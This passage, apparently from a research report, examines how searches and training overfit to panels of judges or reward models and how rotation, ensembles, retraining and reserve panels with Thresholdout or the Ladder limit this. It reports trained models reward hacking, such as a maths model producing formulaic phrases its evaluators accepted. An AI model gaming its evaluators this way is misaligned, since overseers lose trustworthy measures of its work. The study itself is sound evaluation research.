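A language model usually writes the candidates in an objective search, and judges may favour a model that resembles them. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine judges marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

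Training can make models resemble each other even if they otherwise have little in common. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by larger models, then had the larger models judge the students. They measured favouritism by comparing the win rate a judge gave its own student with the average win rate two judges gave that student.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | How far the judge's win rate for the student exceeded the average |
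|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The bias almost disappeared when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote the training answers and did the judging, so a team can't assume it exists from the training history alone. Style explains part of it, since the measured bias fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the GPT-4o and Gemini students' answers to neutralise their style.

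The driving team's judges watch videos and never read the reward functions, so they can't reward the style of the code. A search over prompts is more exposed to style bias, because the judges usually read text produced by the model under test. If that model learned from GPT-4o's answers, a panel of several GPT models could share a preference for that model's style. At least one judge should come from a model family with no known connection to the models that write the prompts or the answers.

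### What five judges added to a search

Static tests measure how often a panel is wrong, but a search selects for the candidates that the panel overrates most. Afrin and Shihab tested selection directly, with five reward models as judges. They had a small language model write up to 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, then compared all 31 panels that can be formed from the five judges. Every panel scored the same answers, and the correct solutions were known. The final results come from 120 problems that the researchers had set aside.

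The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the winning score's overstatement by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. The panel clearly made the winning score more accurate, but it improved the choice of answers much less.

The researchers also tried several ways to combine the five scores.

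| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Judge that did best on earlier problems | 9 |
| CARE, which models influences shared by the judges | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

A difference of one problem is well within chance, so no rule reliably beat the plain average. No rule clearly reduced overstatement further, either. Kohli's attempts to weight judges by their accuracy or error patterns also helped little. Even with access to correct answers, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges. Weighting can reduce a bad judge's influence, but it can't remove an error that every judge makes.

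The maths experiment is a hard test for a panel, because only about 3% of the language model's attempts were correct. It also selects from one batch, whereas an objective search adapts to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab's mathematical guarantee covers adaptive search only if the panel's errors still average zero, and stay within the same limits, given the search's full history. A search can break this condition by using earlier scores to propose candidates that the panel is likely to overrate.

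### Average or lowest score?

Ranking candidates by their lowest score seems safer than ranking them by their average, because a candidate can't win by fooling one judge. Suppose an ordinary car gets 6 from all three judges, while a car with a trick gets 10 from one judge and 5 from the others. The second car wins on average score, 6.7 to 6, but loses on lowest score, 5 to 6.

The same rule gives every judge a veto. If a good car gets 8 from two judges and 3 from the carsick one, its average of 6.3 is higher than the ordinary car's, but its lowest score is lower. The rule also requires the judges to use a common scale. A judge who marks every car three points lower than the others do is harmless in an average, but will often set the lowest score for every car, and then only that judge's scores count.

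The lowest score is also noisier than the average when errors are normal and independent. With ten judges whose errors each have a variance of 1, the lowest score has a variance of 0.34, about the same as the average of three judges. The lowest score therefore works best when judges make occasional large errors in a candidate's favour, and the average works best when their errors are moderate and go in both directions.

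The experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reflect this trade-off. The researchers trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied both the labels and the true standard. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers.

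With clean labels, all three rules for combining the reward models' scores (the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement) avoided a late fall in real quality. With the reversed labels, quality eventually fell when the scores were averaged, but not with the other two rules. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the problem, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five reward models.

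Disagreement between the reward models did work as a warning in this experiment. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy against the models' average score with the reversed labels, disagreement grew about 2.5 times. With the penalty for disagreement, it grew by only about 20%. Without the penalty, the policy had apparently been finding answers that only some of the models overrated, an error that disagreement can detect.

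Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used preferences from people and tested two kinds of panel. In one, the reward models differed only in the random seed of their later training. In the other, they also differed in the seed used for pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text). The models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data, but on two of the three tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs gave different answers the top score, out of the same 16, more than half the time. Panels with different pretraining seeds protected better against overfitting, and both kinds of panel did better than a single reward model.

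Neither kind of panel eliminated the problem. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, policies trained for summary quality made them too long, and chat assistants overused stock answer formats. All the reward models on a panel tended to reward these habits. In these experiments, taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other rules for combining scores, including the average and the median. Coste and colleagues found the opposite, which may reflect different kinds of errors, since they had deliberately added many wrong labels.

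For most panels, the plain average is a sensible default. The driving team could also check each judge's score for the final few cars and investigate any car that leads only because of one judge's score. That would catch the trick without giving the carsick judge a veto in every round.

### When the whole panel is fooled

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as the number of reward models grows, training against the panel approaches the result of training against the true standard if the models' errors average out to zero, or a biased standard if they share a bias. Adding more models with the same bias therefore doesn't correct it.

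In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, for example, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on school maths problems without showing it the correct answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. At first, the model served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

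Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: Qwen itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. They report that the model rediscovered empty reasoning patterns that most evaluators accepted.

This failure is more striking because the experiment averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, which heavily penalises a candidate that any one evaluator scores low. For example, if three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of only 31%. The scoring therefore already worked somewhat like a lowest-score rule. The experiment is still a limited test of variety, because three of the four evaluators had only 3 or 4 billion parameters and one was the model in training.

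Information from outside the panel did help. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator's instructions included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they included it for 1%. The model in training had no information about which problems the evaluator would check against a known answer, so any empty but persuasive solution risked being marked wrong.

This training used problems with checkable answers, which an objective search often lacks. The driving team can't look up the correct score for a car, but it could occasionally run the car for many hours and count near misses.

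## Does changing the evaluators between rounds help?

The driving team may not be able to use a large panel in every round, but it could keep the panel at three and change its members between rounds. The carsick judge would then influence one round instead of the whole search. People use "rotation" for four practices, which protect against different errors.

| Practice | What the driving team would do | What can average out |
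|---|---|---|
| Cycling through a fixed pool | Find nine judges and use three per round, in a set order | Differences among the nine |
| Drawing at random from a fixed pool | Pick three of the nine by lot each round | The same differences, less evenly |
| Recruiting new evaluators | Find three new people for every round | Differences among everyone recruited |
| Varying a judge's prompt | Keep one language-model judge and reword its instructions | Only the effects of the wording |

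### Rotation in the linear model

In the invented linear model from earlier, each round moves the search in the direction its panel prefers. Preferences that everyone shares push the search the same way every round. The judges' personal tastes push it in different directions when the panel changes, so they partly cancel. Rotation therefore makes judge-specific error act more like noise, which slows the search but doesn't build up in the result.

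If all the judges serve equally often, the search as a whole follows their average taste. The earlier formula for the share of attainable quality still applies, but J now counts everyone who served at any point. With D = 9 and |w|² = 1, it becomes

share = 1 / √(1 + 9/J)

With three fixed judges, the search produces a car with 0.50 of the quality of the best possible car at the same distance from the original. With nine judges in full rotation, the figure is 0.71. With three new judges in each of twelve rounds, 36 in total, it is 0.89.

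The table shows what happens to the car itself over twelve rounds of sixteen cars.

| Who judges | Real gain | Gain according to everyone who judged | Distance from the original car | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same three every round | 10.6 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 0.50 |
| Nine, three per round | 10.6 | 21.2 | 15.0 | 0.71 |
| Three new people every round | 10.6 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 0.89 |
| All nine every round | 15.0 | 30.0 | 21.2 | 0.71 |

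Rotating the evaluators doesn't raise the real gain in this model, because each round still follows only three people. It does remove movement that pleases those three and does nothing for anyone else, which brings the reported gain much closer to the real one. This also matters for the car itself if changing the design does harm that no judge notices. If that harm grows with the square of the distance from the original, the car from the fixed panel would lose 3.2 times as much as the car from the search with new judges every round.

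Cycling through nine judges, three per round, leads in the same direction as using all nine every round. It can't do better than the full pool, and it needs about 41% more rounds to reach the same real gain. That still takes less than half as much judging in total, but the team has to train more cars, which is expensive. Drawing three of the nine at random is slightly worse than a fixed cycle because some judges serve more often. The random draw reaches a share of about 0.68 after twelve rounds.

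No schedule for changing the judges removes the errors they share. If the judges' tastes have a correlation of 0.5, the shares are 0.38 for three fixed judges, 0.41 for nine in rotation and 0.42 for 36. This is a serious problem for language-model judges, which tend to make the same mistakes.

### Taking turns on a fixed set of candidates

The most careful analysis of taking turns is *CyclicJudge*, in which Zhu and colleagues had five language models grade one another. They rotated the judges across the questions of a benchmark, not across the rounds of a search. For n questions, m answers to each, and K judges drawn from a pool of P, they derive

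error variance = V_question/n + V_answer/(nm) + V_rest/(nmK) + (V_judge/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

V_question is the variation between questions, V_answer is the variation between a model's answers to the same question, and V_judge is the variation in how generous the judges are to that model on average. V_rest covers everything else, including noise. As in Anand's formula, only adding judges reduces the last term, which disappears when every judge in the pool takes part (K = P).

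B is the number of judge calls the budget allows per question. The table leaves out V_question/n, which is the same for every method. The last column shows how often the wrong model came first on MT-Bench when B was 5.

| Who scores the answers | Error variance | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | V_judge + (V_answer + V_rest)/(nB) | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | (V_answer + V_judge + V_rest)/(nB) | 33% |
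| All five judges for each answer | (5 × V_answer + V_rest)/(nB) | 27% |
| The five judges in turn | (V_answer + V_rest)/(nB) | 20% |

Having all five judges score the same answer covers only one answer per question, so an unusually good or bad answer counts for more. Having the judges take turns covers five answers with the same number of calls and still gives each judge equal weight. With 50 calls per question, the error rate fell to 0.2% when judges took turns but stayed at about 50% with a single judge. The method mattered less on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, where a single judge picked the wrong winner 20% of the time and the other three methods never did.

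These results come from ranking five finished models, and nothing was adapted in response to the scores, so the experiment did not test whether having judges take turns protects a search from overfitting. A ranking counted as wrong if it differed from the ranking by all five judges on the full data, so the experiment could not detect a bias that all five share. The method cancels only each judge's average bias for or against a model. A judge that scores some questions too high and others too low still adds error, which shrinks as the number of calls grows.

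The driving team could use the same idea within a round. If it films nine clips of each car and nine judges each watch a different one, each car needs nine viewings, the same as when three judges watch three clips each. But each car's score now reflects the average taste of nine people. In the linear model, the team then makes the faster progress of the full pool without extra judging, as long as noise and reactions to particular streets are small.

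### Rotation during training

The published searches don't show whether changing the panel between rounds helps. Neither REvolve nor DarwinTunes, the music experiment, compared a changing panel with a fixed one.

The closest direct test comes from language model training rather than objective search. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used four reward models, each with about 7 billion parameters. For each prompt in a batch of 16, the language model wrote 30 answers, one reward model ranked them, and the language model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. In some runs the reward model changed from batch to batch, either at random or in a fixed order. The final tests had known answers, so the reward models could not inflate the results.

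| Source of the rankings | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, average result of the four | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| One reward model, chosen from a leaderboard | 74.9% | 59.3% |
| Random draw for each batch | 74.7% | 58.3% |
| Fixed order | 75.0% | 58.8% |
| Average score of all four | 73.7% | 57.2% |
| Pairs on which the four agree most | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| LASeR, which learns which reward model to use | 76.3% | 60.7% |

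Rotation beat a typical single reward model by more than a point with Llama but only by 0.1 to 0.6 points with Mistral. Compared with the reward model chosen from the leaderboard, it did about as well with Llama and slightly worse with Mistral. Rotation therefore gives a team some protection against picking a poor judge when it doesn't know which of its judges is best. Most of these results are single runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

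Nguyen and colleagues trained each version until it stopped improving, which took 25 iterations with rotation and 10 with the other methods. This fits the linear model, where rotation takes more rounds than the full pool to reach the same gain.

Rotation also beat averaging the scores of all four reward models, which the linear model doesn't predict. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals between the reward models. Differences in scale may also have contributed, because an average gives more weight to a reward model whose scores vary widely. Using the pairs on which the reward models agreed avoids that problem, and it did better than either kind of rotation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rotation is better than a well-combined panel. It also compares only final accuracy, so it doesn't show whether rotation made the training scores less inflated.

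LASeR favours the reward models whose rankings the language model learns from most easily, which is almost the opposite of rotation. This worked well for LASeR, but it could be risky in a search with a few idiosyncratic judges, because the judge who is easiest to learn from may also be the easiest to please.

### New test cases in every generation

Genetic programming also provides evidence. This form of evolutionary search breeds formulas or programs and scores them on training cases with known answers instead of using judges. If we treat each case as a judge, changing the cases every generation is a form of rotation.

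In *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Gonçalves (2016) evolved formulas that predict how drugs behave in the body. The three data sets covered 131, 234 and 359 drugs, with half of each used for training. In every generation, the algorithm drew a new random subset of the training cases and rescored all the formulas on it.

Whether the search overfitted depended on the size of the subset. With half of the cases or more, it overfitted much as it did with all of them. With 5% of the cases (three to nine drugs), it avoided overfitting and predicted unseen drugs significantly better than the standard method on all three data sets. With a single drug per generation, it also avoided overfitting, but the improvement on unseen drugs was significant on only two data sets.

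On the third, a single case per generation made learning too slow. Gonçalves and Silva had found the same problem in *Balancing Learning and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (2013). They got around it by alternating between one random case and the full training set, which beat the standard method on all three data sets. Inserting a single-case generation only once every ten or more generations did not help.

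A search that learns more slowly might not have had time to overfit. Gonçalves tested this by running two of the mixed versions for 400 and 800 generations instead of 200, so that they used at least as much training data in total as the standard method. The mixed versions still beat the standard method in five of six comparisons. Gonçalves did not extend the runs that used one case every time, so slow learning could explain part of those runs' advantage.

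This is better than the linear model allows, because in that model a rotating pool can at best match the full pool. This may be because a formula that exploits the peculiarities of one drug does badly when the next generation tests it on another, so it dies out before its descendants can exploit them further. In *Experiments on Controlling Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Gonçalves and Silva likewise found that, on a toy problem built to cause overfitting, settings that made successive generations as different as possible reduced it significantly.

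Other researchers have had mixed results. *Using Genetic Programming to Model Software* (2013) notes that drawing new cases each generation, originally a way to save time, also helped with generalisation. But in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (2015), using the whole training set throughout was the best approach or among the best on every data set. That paper concludes that the benefit of random sampling may depend heavily on the data.

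It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from changing the cases. *Efficient approaches to interleaved sampling of training data for symbolic regression* (Azad, Medernach and Ryan, 2014) proposes replacing the single-case generations with random search or with selection for smaller formulas. Neither substitute uses a changing case, so if they protect against overfitting equally well, interrupting the usual selection may matter more than changing the cases.

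Even if rotation is responsible, a panel of people differs from a set of drugs in two ways. Each training case has a measured answer, but a judge's verdict may reflect a taste that few others share. Gonçalves's searches also drew on between about 65 and 180 training cases and scored 500 formulas in each of 200 generations, while the driving team has only a handful of judges and seven rounds, so many quirks would never be judged by someone who dislikes them.

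### Changing only the prompt

The easiest way to rotate evaluators is to reword a language-model judge's instructions. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library for training agents. The library can draw the judge's prompt at random for each call as a defence. In the paper's main result, correct answers to questions about legal contracts rose from 60% to 69%, but this doesn't isolate the effect of varying the prompt.

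The likely benefit depends on where the judge's errors come from. In an invented example, 8 of the 9 units of D come from the language model and 1 from the wording of its prompt. The search then reaches 32% of the attainable quality with one fixed prompt and 33% with an endless supply of new prompts. Kohli's measurements suggest that this example is roughly realistic, since rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of judges.

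Varying the prompt could still stop a search from exploiting a loophole in one wording. Changing the prompt's instructions, not just their wording, may also help. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same three judges reversed their preference when they no longer had the rubric.

### What rotation costs

Scores from different panels are hard to compare. In *CyclicJudge*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.91 on MT-Bench when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 9.62 when Gemini 3 Flash was. A search that switched from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Flash would have recorded a gain of 1.7 points without any change to the candidate. In genetic programming, *Applying Dynamic Training-Subset Selection Methods Using Genetic Programming for Forecasting Implied Volatility* (2020) shows the best score rising and falling as the random training sample changes.

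This can do real damage if the search keeps old scores. A mediocre car that got a 9 from a lenient panel could stay at the top for the rest of the search. The team therefore has to link the rounds, either by keeping some of the judges or by showing some old cars to the new ones. Suppose it does the second, with these invented scores:

| | Old panel | New panel |
|---|---|---|
| Original car | 6.0 | 5.2 |
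| Winner of the last round | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Best new car | not scored | 6.6 |

The new panel rates the new car half a point higher than the last winner. If the panel had not also rated the old cars, the drop in score from 7.5 to 6.6 would have made the new car look worse.

The last winner scored 1.4 lower with the new panel than with the old one. The original car scored 0.8 lower, which suggests that the new panel is stricter in general. The other 0.6 is specific to the winner and could come from noise or from overfitting to the old panel. If the team had shown the new judges only the winner, it could not have separated strictness from overfitting. It would be safer to compare the winner with several old cars that no panel selected, since three new people might happen to dislike the original.

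If some judges stay on between rounds, the team doesn't have to show old cars again, but it has to assume that those judges' standards stay the same, which Takagi's survey gives reason to doubt. If judges compare cars in pairs, their strictness no longer matters within a pair. The team still has to pair old cars with new ones, as Hazra and colleagues did, or the ratings from different rounds will have no common scale.

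Small panels also make selection less reliable in each round. If the team used one new judge per round instead of three, the real gain over seven rounds in the linear model would be 3.9 instead of 6.2. The single judges would influence the final car less than three fixed judges would, but the search would pick worse parents.

New language-model judges need calibration, which means working out what their scores mean. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which uses language models to watch for cheating during training, calibrates each judge separately for each training environment because judges use different parts of the 0–10 scale. Calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of their five judges on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval. A small calibration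 set can also mislead, as Wahi's rubric search suggests.

Every judge who takes part in the search becomes less useful for checking its result, because the search has had a chance to fit that judge's taste. A team that can find 36 judges and uses them all in the search has no fresh ones left for the check. Using 30 and holding back six lowers the share of attainable quality only from 0.89 to 0.88.

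### Retraining the judge instead

When the judge is a trained model, the team can also update it instead of replacing it. This addresses a different problem, which is that a judge may become less accurate as the candidates change.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges trained on answers from older or smaller models stay accurate on answers from stronger ones. The judges saw pairs of answers to olympiad-style maths problems, one right and one wrong, both written by the same language model, and had to pick the right one. The weaker models solved about 25% of the problems and the stronger models about 45%. With all three base models and all three training methods tried, the judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers, and retraining it on such answers helped. The gains were small when the judge was trained only to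 imitate good judgments, and largest with a method that also used examples of bad ones.

Judges trained on the newer answers also handled the older ones fairly well. Training on the old answers and then the new ones balanced performance on both sets better than training on either alone. Since a search can return to an earlier design, a team that updates its judge should probably keep some early candidates in the training data.

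This experiment did not optimize anything against the judges, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) optimized policies against reward models in simulations, with a stronger reward model as the true standard. Retraining the reward model over successive rounds reduced overfitting to it, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the overfitting never disappeared. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

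WebRL, a system for training agents that use websites, also updates its reward model using the agent's current behavior. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, says this reduces the mismatch an agent can exploit but lists robustness under long optimization as an open problem.

Retraining needs new labels, and the errors it can fix depend on where those labels come from. In the simulations, they came from the true standard, which a real team doesn't have. If the driving team trained a model to imitate its three judges and had the same judges label the cars from each new round, the model would keep predicting their opinions accurately as unfamiliar cars appeared. It would also reproduce the carsick judge's dislike of late braking more accurately than before. Only labels from other people or from driving records could correct that bias.

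## How can a reserve panel check the search without being used up?

Rotation and retraining may reduce overfitting, but they don't measure how much of the final gain is real. To measure that, the driving team needs a reserve panel of judges who have had no influence on the search.

At the end of the search, the team shows the original car and the winner to both panels. Everyone watches the same clips without knowing which car is which. Each judge scores both cars, which cancels out differences in strictness. The team then calculates

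excess gain = search panel's gain − reserve panel's gain

where each gain is the winner's score minus the original's. The search panel has to score both cars again, because its scores from the search include luck. In the invented ten-point example, the search panel's gain is 1.2 after re-scoring and the gain among many new judges is 0.6, so the excess is 0.6. Errors that both panels share cancel out, so this check can't detect them.

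If the reserve judges watched new streets, a smaller gain could be due to the change of judges or the change of streets. Separating the two effects would require the search panel to watch the new streets as well.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* describes a search that chose its winning prompt on 24 tasks. The gain was 0.202 on those tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.079 on 500 tasks on new topics with the same judges. The researchers attributed the drop to selection on a few tasks under a noisy judge. Memorisation also seemed plausible, since answers to training questions made up almost half of the winning prompt, but the gain on those questions was only 0.090. The gap between the gains on the 24 and 500 tasks was 0.123 in this search, and 0.160 and 0.034 in two repeats, so a single search is a poor guide to how much a method usually overfits.

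Reserve judges can also check a ranking. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) describes models trained against GPT-5.4 and re-scored by two other judges. For the Qwen models, the scores changed, but the two training methods and the untrained model stayed in the same order. This supports the ranking but does not measure how inflated GPT-5.4's scores were.

### More judges or more clips?

How small an excess the team can detect depends mainly on the number of reserve judges. Suppose the winner's gain varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 1 point, and from clip to clip for the same judge with a standard deviation of 1.5. If *m* reserve judges each watch *I* clips of each car, the standard error of their average gain is

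√(1/m + 2.25/(m × I))

Adding clips shrinks only the second term. Differences between clips that affect both panels equally cancel, so the formula leaves them out. A conventional test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 2.8 standard errors.

| Reserve judges | Clips of each car per judge | Total viewings of each car | Smallest excess detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
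| 3 | 10 | 30 | 1.8 points |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.0 points |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.9 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.6 points |

Thirty judges who each watch one clip of each car can detect a smaller excess than three judges who each watch a hundred clips of each car, with a tenth of the total viewing. The driving team needs 27 reserve judges with ten clips each, or 23 with a hundred clips each, to detect its excess of 0.6. It needs as many to show that the real gain, also 0.6, is above zero. Ten judges with ten clips each would show this only about 40% of the time. These figures assume that the team already knows how much judges vary. The test is weaker if the team has to estimate this from three people.

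Simulations of text evaluation support the same conclusion. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), simulated raters scored equally good summarisers on 100 documents, with three ratings per summary. When the same three people did all the rating, standard tests found a difference in about 40% of trials instead of the intended 5%. Tests that allowed for raters' habits avoided this error but rarely found real differences when there were few raters. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that three raters and 100 items, the most common design at one 2019 conference, can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. Pandita and colleagues resampled ratings of social media comments that the same people had rated in batches. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings if they ignored the batches and 2,500 if they kept each batch's raters together.

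In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating for each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of half as many documents, for the same budget. This result concerns the number of ratings per document, not the number of different people giving them. According to *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, the most powerful design for a given number of ratings has many people who each rate different documents. The driving team could likewise give each reserve judge different streets, as long as the search panel covers all of those streets.

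### Can the reserve judges tell good cars apart?

A reserve panel may find no gain because its judges can't tell the two cars apart. Teams often screen a language-model judge by how well its scores correlate with reference scores across a whole data set, but a high correlation can hide this weakness.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analysed GPT-5's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but among answers to the same prompt it was 0.27. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. A judge can correctly give low scores when every model answers a prompt poorly, yet still fail to identify the best answer.

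Choosing the answer that the GPT-5 judge scored highest gave only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, but the judge was no better at the difficult choices.

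In one test on 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers directly and 21.1% when it scored them separately. But in a test with a strict budget, comparing every pair among four answers did worse than separate scoring.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents were also less accurate at picking the one sound attempt from several flawed ones than at picking it over a single flawed one. Some drop is expected, since each extra alternative is another chance to make a mistake.

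The driving team should therefore test its reserve judges on pairs of fairly good cars whose long-run records it knows. Including terrible cars would make the judges look better than they are. Landesberg studied single choices by a fixed judge, so the figures don't show how well such a judge performs when a search adapts to it.

### How each look uses up the reserve

A reserve score is an unbiased check only if it had no influence on which car the team chose. Suppose the team shows the winners of all seven rounds to ten reserve judges and keeps the judges' favourite. If the cars are equally good and each car's average score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, the favourite's score is too high by 0.47 points on average. This is a winner's curse, and it arises because the team used the reserve judges as a second search panel.

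The reserve judges can also influence the search indirectly. If they dislike a car and the team responds by running two more rounds, the next car depends partly on those judges' tastes. Checking early does no harm if the team would continue the same way regardless of the result, but then it could wait until the end. A team that wants to act on interim checks has to limit what each one reveals, because even rough scores were enough for the leaderboard attack described earlier.

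### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in their 2015 paper, answers from the training data unless the holdout clearly disagrees. If the search panel plays the part of the training data and the reserve panel that of the holdout, the procedure is:

1. Choose a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget of disagreements. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each car that the team submits, calculate the average score from each panel.
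3. Add fresh noise to the threshold and compare it with the difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, report the search panel's average.
5. If the difference is above it, report the reserve panel's average plus noise, take one from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.
6. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Someone outside the team, or a program, has to compare the two panels' scores so that the team never sees the reserve scores. While the panels agree, the team learns only that they agree. In theory, the number of comparisons can grow exponentially with the size of the reserve panel, provided the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size.

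Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout in the coin-flip experiment where a classifier had scored 63% accuracy on an ordinary holdout. With a threshold of 0.04, it prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried real information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

The formal guarantee is useless for ten judges. To keep the answers for seven cars within 0.1 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement, the theorem requires about 970,000 judges. With ten judges, the margin of error is ±31. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and they used less cautious settings in their own experiment.

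An informal version may still help. The team would compare gains instead of scores, so that a stricter reserve panel doesn't use up the budget. Suppose the gain for a car varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the search hasn't fitted the car to its panel, the difference between the average gain from three search judges and that from ten reserve judges has a standard deviation of about 0.10. With a threshold of 0.2, the search panel's gain would exceed the reserve panel's by more than the threshold for only about 2% of such cars. But the driving team's excess of 0.6 on a ten-point scale is only 0.06 on the scale used here, so it would usually go unnoticed. The procedure can warn the team of a large failure during the search, but measuring a moderate one requires a final check.

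### The Ladder

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for leaderboards, needs no noise or budget. With a reserve panel, it works like this:

1. Choose a step size, such as 0.1.
2. Have the reserve panel score each car that the team submits.
3. If the average beats the best reported score by more than one step, round it to the nearest step, report it and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

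Small differences stay hidden, so the search can't combine them as the leaderboard attack does. On a scale from 0 to 1 with steps of 0.1, the best score can rise only about ten times, no matter how many cars the team submits. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best reported score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for *k* submissions and *n* data points. The drawback is that the team gets no score for a car that fails to set a clear record.

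This guarantee is also too weak for ten judges. For seven cars and a step of 0.1, the margin is about ±2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best step only reduces it to about ±1.5.

Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets the step automatically. A new candidate must beat the current best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. With a large sample, an equally good candidate would pass by luck about 16% of the time, so a small panel should probably use a larger step. If ten judges' differences between two cars have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.047, and a step of 0.1 would let through about 2% of equally good cars.

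### Pass or fail

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) reduces the feedback further. The analyst learns only whether each hypothesis passes, and stops after one or a few have passed.

Stopping at the first pass limits how much the panel's answers can influence the search. Every answer before then is "fail", so the team could in principle have listed in advance which car it would submit after each failure. Seven submissions therefore involve only seven possible cars. If the team continued after a pass, the seven submissions could come from as many as 127 possible cars. With ten judges whose scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.15, the earlier 95% margin of ±0.11 for a single car grows to about ±0.16 for seven possible cars and ±0.26 for 127.

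Thresholdout uses up its budget when many candidates overfit, whereas this method keeps working after a very large number of failures. This method doesn't show the size of the gain, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another holdout for the final estimate.

The table shows how many judges the worst-case formulas require for a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The last row covers one car, and the others cover seven.

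| Method | What it reports | Judges required |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout, budget of one | Search panel's score, unless the reserve disagrees | 970,000 |
| The Ladder, with the best step size | New records only | 25,000 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | One yes or no per car | 280 |
| A single check after the search | The reserve score | 180 |

### Frozen holdouts in practice

Wahi used a simpler rule in the commercial prompt searches. The software split each suite of test cases into search cases and held-out cases once, before the search. The models that proposed and reviewed changes saw only the search cases, and the software took only the overall pass rate from the held-out cases. It gave a warning if the pass rate rose on the search cases but not on the held-out cases.

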